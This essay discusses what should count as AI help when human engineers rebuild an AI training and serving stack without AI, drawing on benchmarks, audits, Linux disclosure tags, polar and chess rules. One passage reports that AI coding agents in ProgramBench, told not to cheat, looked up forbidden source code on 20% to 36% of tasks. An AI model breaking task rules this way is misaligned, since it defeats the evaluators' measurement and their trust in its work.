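# What counts as rebuilding an AI system without AI help when the tools and documents are AI-made

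## What a rebuild test is and why its "no AI" rule needs defining

In a rebuild test, people must reconstruct a working system without access to the original. Here, the system is the software that trains an AI model and serves its answers to users, and human engineers must rebuild it without AI. The organisers withhold the original source code (the text programmers write, rather than the machine instructions a computer runs), set a standard of performance and see whether the team can reach it.

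Most of that is easy to specify, but "without AI" is hard because engineers start from compilers, libraries, manuals and search tools, and AI has written or curated much of that material.

### Why anyone would want such a test

AI now writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, by the companies' own figures. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more and an Anthropic employee who describes days when everything breaks for reasons the employee doesn't understand. They know of no published safety regime for frontier AI that requires proof of human understanding before work can continue, so they propose oral audits.

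*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that people who stop reading the code could go back to reading it when they had to. It builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation about automation that the more a system does, the more its operator's skills fade, so the operator is least prepared when stepping in matters most. It is a position paper, and the studies it draws on concern people such as essay writers and users of coding assistants, not teams repairing a training system. How much skill people inside AI companies have lost is unknown, which is a reason to test for it.

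Software teams have long estimated who understands a program from who wrote it. One such measure, the truck factor, is the smallest number of developers whose departure would stall a project. *The Substrate Collapse* (Wheeler, 2026) argues that AI has broken this inference, because a person who merges an AI-written module gets a line in the record whether they understood all of it or none of it. It also argues that no reweighting of such records, even by depth of review, could repair them. That seems too strong, since people who review at length presumably understand more on average. Still, evidence of understanding has to come from what people can do, such as predicting how a system will behave on new inputs or finding where to make a change. Rebuilding the system is a particularly demanding test of this kind.

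### What the stack contains

Engineers use "the stack" to mean the layers of software and hardware that train a model and serve its answers. The model code is at the top. It is usually a fairly short Python program that describes the number, width and order of the network's layers.

It is built on a tensor library, the best known of which is PyTorch. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, and a model's weights (the adjustable numbers that training tunes), inputs and intermediate results are all tensors. The library also performs automatic differentiation. It records each operation as the model computes, then works backwards through the record, applying the chain rule. If the error is $L = f(g(w))$ for some weight $w$, the library multiplies $f'(g(w))$ by $g'(w)$ to find how much $L$ would change if $w$ changed slightly. A real model has millions or billions of weights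 and a much longer chain, but the procedure is the same. The training loop then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, fetches more text and repeats, periodically saving a copy of the weights (a checkpoint).

The arithmetic itself happens on GPUs, accelerator chips that carry out thousands of operations at once. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on such a chip. The one that matters most for language models computes attention, the step in which each position in a text draws information from the others:

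$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tensors computed from the text, $d$ is the width of their rows, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The formula fits on one line, but a fast kernel for it takes more code because the table of scores grows with the square of the text's length. A good kernel processes the table in tiles so that it never writes the whole table to the chip's main memory.

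Large models also need many GPUs, which need code to communicate with each other. In the simplest arrangement, each GPU processes a different batch of text, and the GPUs then add up their derivatives so that all copies of the model change identically. Bigger models need more complex arrangements. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a training stack from the Allen Institute for AI that spreads different parts of one model over different GPUs. The stack has run models of up to 1.2 trillion weights on as many as 512 GPUs. Its checkpoints record where each saved piece belongs in the whole model, so a run can stop on one arrangement of GPUs and resume on another.

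Serving a trained model is a separate job. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (Singh, Pflueger and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three levels. The first is compressing the model, for instance by storing its weights with fewer digits. The second is compiling it into efficient kernels for the target chip. The third is running the service, which means deciding which requests to admit, grouping them into batches and managing memory.

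Engineers make all of this with a toolchain. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions. The compiler for Nvidia's chips splits a program in two. It passes the part for the ordinary processor to a conventional compiler and translates the kernels separately. A library is ready-made code that other programs call. A build system tracks which files depend on which and runs the compilers in the right order with the right settings. A debugger lets an engineer pause a running program and inspect it. Few people who train models look at how these tools work internally.

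### What the organisers take away

The most fully worked-out rebuild test, *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), tests AI agents. For each of 200 open-source programs, from small command-line utilities to the SQLite database, it gives an agent only the compiled program and its user documentation. The agent may run the program but can't read the file's contents, use the internet or see the tests that will judge its work (a median of 770 per program). Those tests compare only behaviour, so a rebuild can pass even if it uses a different language and different algorithms. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces the agent's instructions, which prohibit finding the existing source code, wrapping the original program in new code and installing the original tool.

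Yang and colleagues also tried leaving internet access on and telling the agents not to cheat. For the three stronger of four models, a panel of AI judges flagged cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly because the agent had looked up the source code, and the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks. Human engineers may cheat less, but the result is still a reason to remove forbidden material rather than forbid its use and check afterwards.

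The closest everyday equivalent for people is a university course. The spring 2026 version of Stanford's CS336 has students write a tokenizer (which cuts text into the units a model reads), a language model, an attention kernel and distributed training code. Students may ask a chatbot about low-level programming or general concepts, but they may not have it solve the problem. The staff strongly encourage them to switch off AI autocomplete, and they should not look at existing implementations. They don't have to build PyTorch or Triton, the language they use to write the attention kernel.

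### Where a ban on chatbots stops

Both sets of rules work fairly well because each forbids something clearly defined, either one program's source code or a request for the answer. "AI help" has no such clear boundary. Even if the organisers of a human rebuild test bar chatbots from the room, disable autocomplete and cut the network, the team will still be using tools and documents made by AI.

Some of that work consists of tools. In *VibeTensor*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write a complete tensor library, with automatic differentiation and GPU memory management, in about two months. Humans set goals and priorities but did not review individual changes; the agents kept a change when builds and tests passed. Mixed human and AI authorship is harder to handle. Tao and colleagues state that they used AI tools to help develop their codebase and kernels and to help draft the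 long technical report that explains them, so an engineer who studies the stack encounters AI's work in both the code and the explanation. AI's work can also be hard to detect. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) presents a system that scores AI-written kernels and can swap the best into widely used serving engines without changing the engines' code, so someone who inspected that code for signs of AI might find none.

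The same is true of documents. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI product of about a million lines in which AI wrote everything, including the tests, build configuration, internal tools, documentation and design history. Its custom linters (programs that check code against a team's rules) print error messages with instructions for the next agent on how to fix the fault. A human who ran one of those linters would be using a tool and reading AI-written advice at the same time.

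Even the examiners' materials may be AI-made. In ProgramBench, an agent generated the tests and prepared the documentation by removing anything that revealed the implementation. If organisers used the same method for a human test, the team would start with AI-edited manuals.

Whether AI-made tools and documents count as help depends on what the test is for. On one view, it doesn't matter whether an AI wrote the compiler, because a compiler only translates what the team writes and contributes no ideas about attention kernels. But if the aim is to learn whether people could carry on with no AI at all, a compiler that only an AI can repair is as real a dependency as a chatbot. Both views are reasonable, and they call for different rules. Three versions of the test cover most cases, and all of them exclude live help, meaning output that an AI produces during the test in response to what the team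 is doing.

- The strict version allows no live help, and no AI-made tool or document anywhere in the materials.
- The tool-permitted version allows no live help; the team may run AI-made tools but may not read AI-written documents.
- The documentation-permitted version allows no live help; the team may run AI-made tools and may read AI-written documents.

Nobody appears to have published a rebuild test protocol that settles these rules, so the evidence has to come from related work: building compilers up from very small starting programs, AI-written system software, audits of what engineers understand, and experiments that had to keep a control group from using AI.

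### The case of the eight engineers

This report uses one invented example throughout. Eight engineers must rebuild the five parts below, use them to train a small language model to a set loss, and serve it at a set speed. AI wrote most of the original, and the organisers have locked away its source code.

| Part to rebuild | What it must do | What it still rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor library with automatic differentiation | Store arrays, run operations on them, compute derivatives | Compilers for the processor and the GPU, the GPU driver, a build system |
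| Attention kernel | Compute attention quickly on the GPU | A kernel language and its compiler, the chip maker's manuals |
| Multi-GPU communication | Add up derivatives across chips | The driver, the links between chips and their documentation |
| Training loop | Feed in text, update weights, save checkpoints | A language interpreter, file formats, prepared text |
| Inference server | Accept requests, batch them, return answers | Networking libraries, the operating system |

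The job is small by industry standards, though larger than it first looks. *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes a project of the same name by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which builds a complete chat model, from training to web page, in around 8,000 lines of code. Training the model takes about four hours on a rented eight-GPU machine and costs roughly $100. But nanochat uses PyTorch, while the eight engineers have to write their own tensor library. The core of VibeTensor, one such library, is about 63,500 lines long, not counting tests. A careful team could write much less, since the case needs only the operations that one small model uses.

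The loss is the model's average surprise at each next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that it has not trained on:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A target for $L$ is a stiffer requirement than a set of tests on separate parts. Xu and colleagues report a fault in which leftover values in GPU memory contaminated the derivatives and sent training off course only after many steps, and they stress that an operation which matches a reference once can still fail when a training loop repeats it. They caught many such errors by comparing results with PyTorch's. The eight engineers would badly want the same reference, and whether they may have it depends on the version of the test and on who wrote that copy of PyTorch.

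Speed depends on the toolchain as well as the team, which complicates the speed target. Singh and colleagues cite measurements of one image-recognition network on one small Nvidia computer, where an answer took 2.3 milliseconds under the fastest of five serving frameworks and 285 under the slowest. If organisers set the target with a modern, partly AI-written compiler and then gave the team an older one, they could fail eight people whose code was sound.

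## Which kinds of AI involvement count as help

Suppose one of the eight engineers wants to know why a fast attention kernel keeps a running maximum for each row of scores. (Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score, which overflows for large scores unless the kernel first subtracts the row's largest score. A kernel that works in tiles can't find the largest score until it reaches the last tile, so it keeps the largest so far and corrects its earlier sums as it goes.) She could get the same explanation, word for word, from a chatbot during the test, from a manual that an AI wrote last year, or from her memory of an AI tutor she used before she joined the team.

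Only the chatbot's answer is live help, which all three versions of the test exclude. The manual is inherited help, meaning AI work that was done before the test and is now part of the tools, documents or search indexes the team uses. What the engineer remembers is learned help, meaning what AI taught the engineers before the test.

A practical way to tell live, inherited and learned help apart is to ask what the organisers would have to change to remove each. They can remove live help by switching off a model or cutting a network cable. They would have to find other materials to remove inherited help, and other engineers to remove learned help. A language model stored on a laptop gives live help even with no network, because it generates new answers from its old weights. An AI-written manual is still inherited help if an engineer first opens it on day three of the rebuild.

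A team can also have an answer in its documents without understanding it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) calls a repository that contains an answer a resource, and says a group understands the answer only if there are usable connections between that resource and what its people can do. So it is hard to tell from the documents alone how much help a team has inherited. Three hundred AI-written pages on GPU communication might save the team a week or no time at all, depending on who reads them.

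### Four criteria and five hard cases

These names sort AI's involvement by how it reaches the team. They don't settle which of it should count against a claim to have rebuilt the system without AI. Four criteria look plausible:

- Timing: AI output counts if an AI produced it after the test began.
- Responsiveness: it counts if it answers the problem that this team faces.
- Substitution: it counts if it does the thinking that the test is meant to measure.
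- Dependence: it counts if the team would have failed without it.

All four would normally count it as help if a team that couldn't write the attention kernel had a chatbot write it on request. They differ on less obvious cases.

| Case | Timing | Responsiveness | Substitution | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI code completion | Counts | Counts | Counts if it writes the loop, not if it finishes a name | Rarely counts for any one line |
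| AI summary above search results | Usually counts, unless the search company stored it earlier | Counts | Depends on the question | Rarely counts if the pages below it are good |
| Saved chat log | Doesn't count | Counts if the chat was about the same problem | Often counts | Unclear |
| AI-written error message | Doesn't count, though it appears during the test | Unclear | Counts if it gives the repair as well as the fault | Rarely counts |
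| Printed book of AI answers for this test | Doesn't count | Counts | Counts | Counts if the team is weak |

Timing alone can't separate minor help from substantial help in code completion. The same product, with the same settings, will finish a long variable name, which saves typing, and write the inner loop of a kernel, which is a good part of the job. Organisers can't easily allow one without the other, so it makes sense to turn AI completion off and keep the older kind, which lists names already declared in the program and needs no language model.

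A test based on timing is hard even to apply to search summaries. The search company may have generated the text a second ago or stored it last week after someone else's query. The engineer who reads it can't tell which, and it makes little difference to her. Some trials with a no-AI control group block these summaries.

A saved chat log can help as much as a live chatbot. Suppose an engineer once asked an AI why her own tensor library computed wrong derivatives when it added a small array to a large one. The library had stretched the small array to fit, so each number in the small array affected many results, and she had to sum the derivatives over the stretched dimension. If the team meets the same fault and she has the log with her, they can use it to solve the problem about as quickly as they would with a live model. If she only remembers the fix, it counts as learned help.

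Responsiveness is too broad a criterion because it would count ordinary error messages as AI help. An AI may have written the text of a message months ago, but the tool prints it because of something the team has just done. Compilers reacted to what programmers typed for decades before language models existed, so a reaction can't be enough. A better criterion is whether the AI had the team's problem as input when it produced the text. This excludes ordinary error messages but still counts the answer book.

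Error messages differ in how much of the builder's work they replace. "Expected 64 columns, found 128" reports a measurement, while "Divide by the square root of the row width before the softmax" gives the solution. The OpenAI linters that Lopopolo described are closer to the second because their messages include repair instructions.

Dependence seems the most objective of the four, but it is very hard to measure. An aid matters to the extent that $p_1$, a team's chance of reaching its targets with the aid, exceeds $p_0$, its chance without it. But one team of eight gives only one result, either with the aid or without it. To distinguish a 90% success rate from a 50% one with reasonable confidence, organisers would need around 20 teams with the aid and 20 without, or more than 300 engineers.

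Testing aids one at a time can also mislead. Suppose two AI-written manuals cover the same material, and the team would succeed 90% of the time with either or both manuals, but 20% of the time with neither. Removing one manual doesn't change the team's chance of success, so by this criterion neither counts as help, although together they account for most of that chance. The criterion can also count too much as help. It would include electricity, because the team would fail without it, even though electricity did not rebuild the tensor library.

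If the organisers want to know whether people could carry on with no AI at all, though, dependence is close to what they are trying to measure. Substitution suits a test of whether the engineers have the ideas, but the organisers must write down in advance which thinking they mean to measure. They will disagree about this, for example about whether choosing a tile size is part of the test or may be left to a compiler.

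### The answer book

The printed book shows most clearly that timing alone can't determine which AI involvement counts as help. The evening before the test, an organiser who knows the task could have a strong AI write out the derivative rule for every operation, a complete attention kernel with comments, the order in which the GPUs should exchange data, and the faults a team is likely to meet and how to fix them. The organiser could then print all this with an index and switch the AI off. The next morning, the team could copy the kernel from the book with no AI running.

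Judged by timing, that team had no AI help. But if the organisers had moved the official start to the previous afternoon, the book would have counted as AI help, even though the engineers would have read the same pages and done the same work.

A book is less helpful than a chatbot because it covers only what its author foresaw, and the reader has to match her own fault to an entry. This is why timing works tolerably well as a criterion in ordinary cases, where most documents come from authors who have never heard of the test. But the difference is one of degree, and it shrinks as the book gets longer and its index improves. It is also a difference in how well the help fits the team's problem, so anyone who uses it to defend timing is already judging by responsiveness rather than timing.

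I think AI involvement should count as help when it substitutes for the rebuilders' own work, and that a rule about its timing is an easy way to enforce part of this standard.

 

Organisers can check an unplugged cable much more easily than they can judge how much of the thinking a page contains.

The strict and tool-permitted versions of the test exclude the book because it is an AI-written document. The documentation-permitted version, as worded, allows it, so that version needs a further condition that nobody prepared the documents with this test in mind. Tools need a similar condition, since an AI could put the same kernel into a library that the team only has to call.

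### If AI contributed to everything

A sceptic might say that all this line-drawing is hopeless. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If AI contributed to a thing, anyone who uses that thing has AI help.
2. AI has contributed to everything engineers now use, either directly or through something further up the chain.
3. So no engineer is unassisted, and nobody can run a rebuild test without AI.

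The conclusion does follow, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

Premise 1 is too broad because it equates benefiting from something with having someone else do the task. If "AI" is replaced with "other people", it follows that no student has ever sat an exam alone, since other people made the pen and taught the student to read. That is right in one sense, but examiners can still tell a student who used a pen from one who copied a neighbour's answers.

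The sceptic can fairly reply that nobody runs exams to find out what would happen if other people disappeared, whereas some rebuild tests are meant to find out what would happen without AI. Even in those tests, the criterion should be whether people could repair or replace a tool, and who contributed to it is only a clue to that. An AI may have corrected a comma in the manual of a forty-year-old compiler that plenty of people can maintain, and a person who has since died may have written a tool that nobody alive understands.

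Premise 2 is false of anything finished before language models could write code, such as an archived compiler or an old printed textbook. Traces of AI are also less common in recent software than one might expect. Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of AI in proposed code changes across more than 2,000 AI-related open-source repositories. They found no signs in early 2024, but by mid-2026 they found them in 17% of changes. They describe 17% as a minimum, and the true share could be much higher. A team that installed the current version of everything would almost certainly run some AI-written code.

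The phrase "further up the chain" in that premise also relies on the assumption that if an AI patched a compiler, it contributed to every program the compiler has since translated. Engineers can sometimes check this. If the compiler produces identical machine code for a program with and without the patch, the patch contributed nothing to that program's code.

The premise is most convincing when applied to people. Organisers can use an archived compiler from 2019, but they have to recruit present-day engineers, and many who learned the trade recently will have learned some of it from AI. Even if nobody is wholly unassisted, some people may have had less help than others, and a test can measure something useful without a team that has had no AI help at all.

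The three versions of the rebuild test are different replies to the sceptic. Under the strict version, premise 1 holds for both tools and documents, and the reply is to look for materials that make premise 2 false. Under the tool-permitted version, premise 1 is false for tools, and under the documentation-permitted version it is false for documents as well.

### Audits and unaided checks

Among existing proposals, the comprehension audit has one of the clearest written rules on AI use. During the audit meeting, the people responsible for a piece of research may use AI assistants to navigate and display their work, but not to analyse it or generate answers. This is almost purely a rule against substitution, since it allows some live help but forbids using AI to do the explaining.

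Under the proposal, rehearsed or AI-generated answers don't count as understanding. The meeting is held at short notice, and auditors may depart from their agenda to follow up on anything that sounds memorised. Contributors must also disclose any answer that relies on something they learned after making the contribution, because the audit covers what they understood at the time.

The rule wouldn't transfer neatly to the eight engineers, because people in an audit are navigating work they already answer for, while in a rebuild finding the right place is often the hard part. An AI that took an engineer to the line where a derivative goes wrong would only have "navigated", even though it had done most of the debugging. A rebuild also has no examiner to question the team, and a copied kernel can meet the same loss and speed targets as one the team understands, so a ban on generated answers would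 need some other means of enforcement. Bodkin and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no real-world experience with the audit rule yet, and they say the grading rubrics need refinement.

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put more weight on when the help is given. They want institutions to specify what a responsible person must still understand, then check that understanding "without real-time assistance". For software engineers, the checks include explaining a program's invariants (conditions that must always hold), diagnosing a planted bug and tracing the causes of an incident. They warn against using assisted explanations to measure comprehension, because the aim is to find out whether someone can still reason when the assistance is missing or in dispute.

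They also say that independence doesn't mean forbidding tools, yet they recommend "tool-independent drills" that remove AI assistance. They most likely mean that the drills should remove AI but keep ordinary tools, which leaves unclear whether an ordinary debugger written by an AI would be allowed.

Their threshold is lower than a rebuild test's in that it doesn't require full manual skill or memorised syntax. Someone could explain exactly why attention needs a running maximum and still be unable to write a kernel that runs at the required speed. Conversely, a team can get a kernel working by trial and error without being able to say why it works, so a rebuild test and an unaided check would catch different failures.

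### A graded road in Antarctica

Polar travellers have argued for years about what counts as help, and one of their disputes resembles the problem of AI-made tools. In late 2018 the American Colin O'Brady skied 932 miles across Antarctica in 54 days, alone and hauling all his supplies. He called it the first solo, unsupported and unassisted crossing. For the last 366 miles he followed the South Pole Traverse, a supply route that vehicles keep smooth. According to *His tale of crossing Antarctica was riveting. But how much was fiction?* (Teasdale 2020), flags mark the route every 400 metres or closer and crews have filled in its crevasses. The polar guide Eric Philips told Teasdale that the route more than doubles a skier's speed and removes the need to navigate.

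In *Request for Retraction*, O'Brady (2020) answered that he had followed his logistics company's definitions. Under those, "unassisted" means human-powered, without aids such as kites, and a road is not that kind of aid. He also quoted Louis Rudd, who skied the same route and finished two days after him. Rudd found the road so rutted and full of soft snow that it was mostly better to ski beside it.

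Nobody disputed that O'Brady had used the road, but there was some disagreement about how much it helped. Much of the dispute was about terminology. The adventurer Alastair Humphreys defines "assist" as outside help, most often resupply by air, a definition that doesn't cover kites. O'Brady describes the 1997 crossing by the Norwegian Børge Ousland, who sometimes used a small sail, as unsupported but assisted. Agnew, in *Colin O’Brady’s solo crossing of Antarctic is first unsupported*, calls Ousland's crossing the first solo *unassisted* one. In the article that proposed a new classification, Explorersweb complained that few people knew what the terms meant and that those who did regularly mixed them up.

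The result was the Polar Expeditions Classification Scheme (PECS). PECS's *A to Z Definitions* drops the term "unassisted" and defines an "unsupported" journey as one that meets every condition on a list. The traveller may not take resupplies, enter buildings unless the authorities direct it, or have a vehicle along, even for psychological support. The traveller also may not use a road or travel within two kilometres of one, except for short crossings and directed routes around bases. Descending the glacier O'Brady took counts as support even if the skier stays off the road. Satellite phones, weather forecasts and advisers on standby are acceptable unless the traveller combines them with another form of aid.

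In a rebuild test, the road would count as inherited help, because other people built it earlier for their own purposes and it doesn't respond to anyone. It would be allowed under the timing and responsiveness criteria but not under substitution, because finding a safe way through crevasses is a large part of what such a crossing tests. A forecast received by satellite phone is live help, and PECS allows it. This is nearly the reverse of the documentation-permitted version, which bans live help and accepts much that others have prepared. Safety explains part of the difference, since many expeditions may not set out without a means of communication.

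The comparison with polar journeys fails partly because a skier can avoid the road by taking another glacier, at greater risk, while an engineer may have no usable compiler that AI didn't help write. The purposes also differ, since polar labels rank achievements and support therefore lowers the value of a journey, but the organisers of a rebuild can still learn what they wanted to know if it uses AI-made tools.

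Under PECS, a journey counts as supported unless it is labelled "unsupported", and this convention would be worth copying. If organisers announce a rebuild "without AI" and don't say which help they excluded, readers should assume they excluded only chatbots.

### Chess engines and tablebases

Chess players have had superhuman software for longer than programmers have, and their rules treat help before a game differently from help during it. For over-the-board games, *Article 11* of the laws of the international chess federation, FIDE, bans notes, sources of information and advice during play, as well as any electronic device the arbiter hasn't approved (FIDE, 2022). Players routinely study openings with engines beforehand, and they may use whatever analysis they remember, but consulting the same analysis on paper during the game is cheating.

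Slower online games have a different rule, which bears on the answer book. Chess.com's *Fair Play Policy* allows opening books in Daily chess, where players have long periods to think, but bans engines, tablebases and anything else that shows the best move. A tablebase is a table of perfect play for positions with only a few pieces left. It is computed long before the game, and the player only looks up positions in it. Lichess' *Fair play* makes the same distinction for correspondence games.

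Two large chess sites have already banned prepared books of machine answers while allowing other books. In the forum thread *What are the limits of daily chess?*, the user Martin_Stahl says in a reply to Prometheus_Fuschs that an opening database is acceptable if it contains no engine evaluations. That is only one user's reading of the policy, but it fits the idea that players may use a book to inform their choice as long as they make the choice themselves.

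Chess is a poor guide to learned help, however. A chess player's opponent will usually steer the game out of anything the player has memorised, and from then on the player must think. Engineers writing the attention kernel face no opponent, so if they know the task in advance, they can memorise the whole solution with an AI's help and never have to go beyond it. Chess organisers can tolerate engine preparation because both players have access to it and the aim is to find out who is better. A rebuild test has an absolute target, so its organisers have more reason to keep the details of the task secret until the start.

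### Clean rooms

Unlike most of these rules, legal clean-room development addresses what people already know. One group studies a competitor's program and writes a description of what it does. A second group, who have never seen the program, write a new one from that description, often with a lawyer checking what the groups send each other. The company can then argue that its programmers copied nothing.

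People now use "clean-room" more loosely. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) defines clean-room reconstruction as building an engine to a specification without access to its source. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) calls an AI-written compiler "clean-room" because the AI had no internet access. Neither usage requires the builder never to have seen the original.

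Another experiment by Liu and colleagues shows why that matters. They deleted the core module of a scientific software package and had AI agents rebuild it from the paper, the README file and the remaining code. The rebuilt modules' line-by-line similarity to the deleted ones ranged from 0.51 to 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match. The closest even reproduced internal variable names and printed messages, which strongly suggests that the model remembered the file from training. When the researchers renamed everything and removed references to the paper, similarity fell to between 0.03 and 0.44, but no model's pass rate fell. The agents evidently could rebuild the module without reproducing the original text, though they may still have known its methods. People remember far less text than models do, but an engineer who worked on the original stack would also bring knowledge of its design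 to the rebuild, even if the repository were locked.

Under the legal procedure, a company can pick engineers who never saw the original. This works less well with AI, because a company can identify the few people who have read a competitor's program, but exposure to AI teaching is spread across the whole profession and isn't recorded. The procedure also lets the describing group pass on a clever method as long as it doesn't pass on the code, because copyright covers a program's text but not its ideas. In a rebuild test, that method may be what the team is supposed to come up with.

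There is a case for not separating engineers by how well they knew the old system. If an AI company lost the use of its models, it would assign the engineers who knew that system best to the rebuild. A test of whether the company could recover should probably include them, but a test of whether engineers in general still have the skill should leave them out.

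## The strict version: nothing AI-made anywhere in the materials

To enforce the strict version, the organisers need to know which tools and documents AI helped make. Published figures mostly measure how much AI writes. When a laboratory reports that AI writes three quarters of its new code, an engineer still can't tell from that figure whether a person wrote a particular source file.

The laboratories' figures also cover only their own work. Anthropic has reported that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development in August 2026. Bodkin and colleagues explain that this means doing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. But the eight engineers would start from compilers, drivers and libraries that other organisations make, and outsiders can't inspect the source of some of these, such as parts of Nvidia's compiler.

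### Traces in open-source code

Bodkin and colleagues searched the public histories of open-source projects for signatures that coding tools add to a change, changes submitted by known AI accounts, and working copies whose names start with a tool's name. The share of merged changes with one of these signs of AI rose from 2.2% in late 2025 to 8.8% in the first quarter of 2026 and 16.4% in the second, slightly below the 17% for all proposed changes.

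This method misses much AI-written code. Code pasted from a chatbot or accepted as an inline suggestion carries no mark of its origin. OpenAI's command-line coding tool leaves no signature by default, and many projects combine a series of commits (individually recorded changes) into one before merging, which can erase any signature. Chatbots and completion tools were already in use by early 2024, so the absence of traces from that period is not evidence that the code was AI-free.

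The 16.4% is a lower bound for the projects in the sample, but not for open source as a whole. Bodkin and colleagues left out organisations with almost no visible AI use, because some of them have tools or policies that hide it. That was sensible for their purposes, but it presumably also removed some projects that don't use AI. Organisers shouldn't apply the figure to a quiet numerical library with three maintainers.

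### The Linux kernel's tag

The eight engineers' machines would almost certainly run the Linux kernel, whose developers have tried harder than those of most projects to record what AI contributed. They were already arguing about disclosure in the summer of 2025 and couldn't agree on which kinds of help should require it (Corbet, 2025, *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*). Sasha Levin asked whether code completion counted, and others brought up compiler diagnostics and editors that understand the programming language. Steve Rostedt suggested that contributors disclose any algorithm an AI creates for them, which is close to the substitution criterion.

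A written rule introduced with Linux 7.0 in spring 2026 asked for an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model version, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). LWN, a news site for Linux developers, found the line on only 31 commits in that release and thought many contributors were leaving it out.

Corbet (2026) counted 706 tagged commits in the first release candidate of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total, in a 1 July post to the mailing-list thread *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*. He wrote that contributors widely ignored the rule and that the project should either enforce it or drop it. In the same thread, Stoakes (2026) quoted Vlastimil Babka, who thought the rule could not be enforced because people can deny having used AI.

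The thread was about Christian Brauner's proposal to shorten the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", on the grounds that naming models gave their makers free advertising. Three weeks later, Corbet (2026) circulated the change as a patch and mentioned at least one maintainer who removed the tags before applying other people's work. The project adopted the short form, which now appears in the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, so the tag no longer records which model helped. The same document tells contributors not to list basic tools such as compilers and editors, so the tag would not show if AI had written part of a compiler.

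By October, Levin was proposing to remove the requirement. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), about 10% of the 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3 carried the tag by the seventh release candidate, and developers believed that actual use was much higher. Several prominent maintainers supported removal, though nobody had merged the change by 16 October. In *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, Posch (2026) thought the removal was certain to go ahead.

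Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes an account of a discussion in which they suggested explaining this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. That helps reviewers, who read the email, but it would help the organisers of a rebuild test much less, because they would be working from a copy of the source and cover letters usually stay in the mailing-list archive.

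The number of tagged commits rose from 31 to roughly 1,850 in three releases. The increase probably reflects both more AI use and more disclosure, but we can't tell from the tags how much comes from each. In a later thread on removing the requirement, Hildenbrand (2026) complained that he learned nothing from a missing tag, and that even when a tag was present, he couldn't tell how the contributor had used the model.

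Organisers might instead restrict the materials to projects that forbid AI contributions. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned them in 2024, and NetBSD, another operating system, requires its core developers to approve them in writing. But Gentoo's ban covers only contributions to Gentoo itself, not the thousands of outside programs it packages. Nvidia doesn't make a GPU driver for NetBSD. Bans also depend on contributors' honesty as much as tags do. Other projects are moving in the opposite direction. Debian voted in August 2026 to accept AI-assisted work with optional disclosure, according to TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*.

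### What counts as AI-made

Even with a complete record, the organisers would face awkward decisions, because the short tag covers different degrees of AI help with a patch. Pinchart (2026) quotes a message from the July thread that lists several, from translating the commit message to writing everything for someone who doesn't understand any of it.

AI translations of human-written documents are hard to judge. Suppose a Japanese engineer wrote a good manual on GPU communication and an AI translated it into English. The ideas are hers, but the AI chose every English word, and a wrong number or a dropped "not" could delay the team by a day. A rule that bars AI-written documents should exclude the translation and allow the original, which isn't much use to a team that can't read Japanese. An AI that only corrected her spelling would have had far less room to change the meaning, but readers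 can't tell how much it changed unless she kept her draft.

AI can also find a fault that a person then repairs. In August 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, said a release candidate was large because it contained many fixes, many of them from reviews by AI tools. In November, the second release candidate of Linux 7.4 also had many AI-assisted fixes, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026). A repair written by a person is human-made in the ordinary sense, even if nobody would have written it without the AI. A workable strict rule would count AI output that remains in the material and ignore AI advice that led a person to write something.

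Some compilers contain machine learning unrelated to chatbots. A compiler often has to decide whether to copy a small function into the place that calls it, which saves a jump but makes the program longer. Programmers traditionally wrote rules of thumb for this, but since about 2021 the LLVM compiler project has offered the option of using a small trained model instead. In 2022 LLVM's C++ library also added short sorting routines that a DeepMind reinforcement-learning system had found. A literal reading of the strict version excludes the sorting routines, which are code that an AI produced, and also the trained model, even though it picks among choices that people programmed.

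That reading is too strict for most purposes. Organisers who distrust AI-made material are worried about systems that can write a plausible program with a fault in it, and a small model that decides whether to copy a function can't do that. They could define AI for the test as a model that generates code or prose, and list the exceptions they know about.

### Detectors

Without records, organisers could try software that guesses from style whether AI wrote a text. OpenAI released such a detector for prose in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of low accuracy. By OpenAI's figures, it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text.

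Newer detectors may do much better, but code is difficult to classify. Programming languages leave less room for style than prose does, and many projects run a formatter that removes what style there is. Detectors also need training examples of known origin, which are hard to find for recent code because its origin is so poorly recorded.

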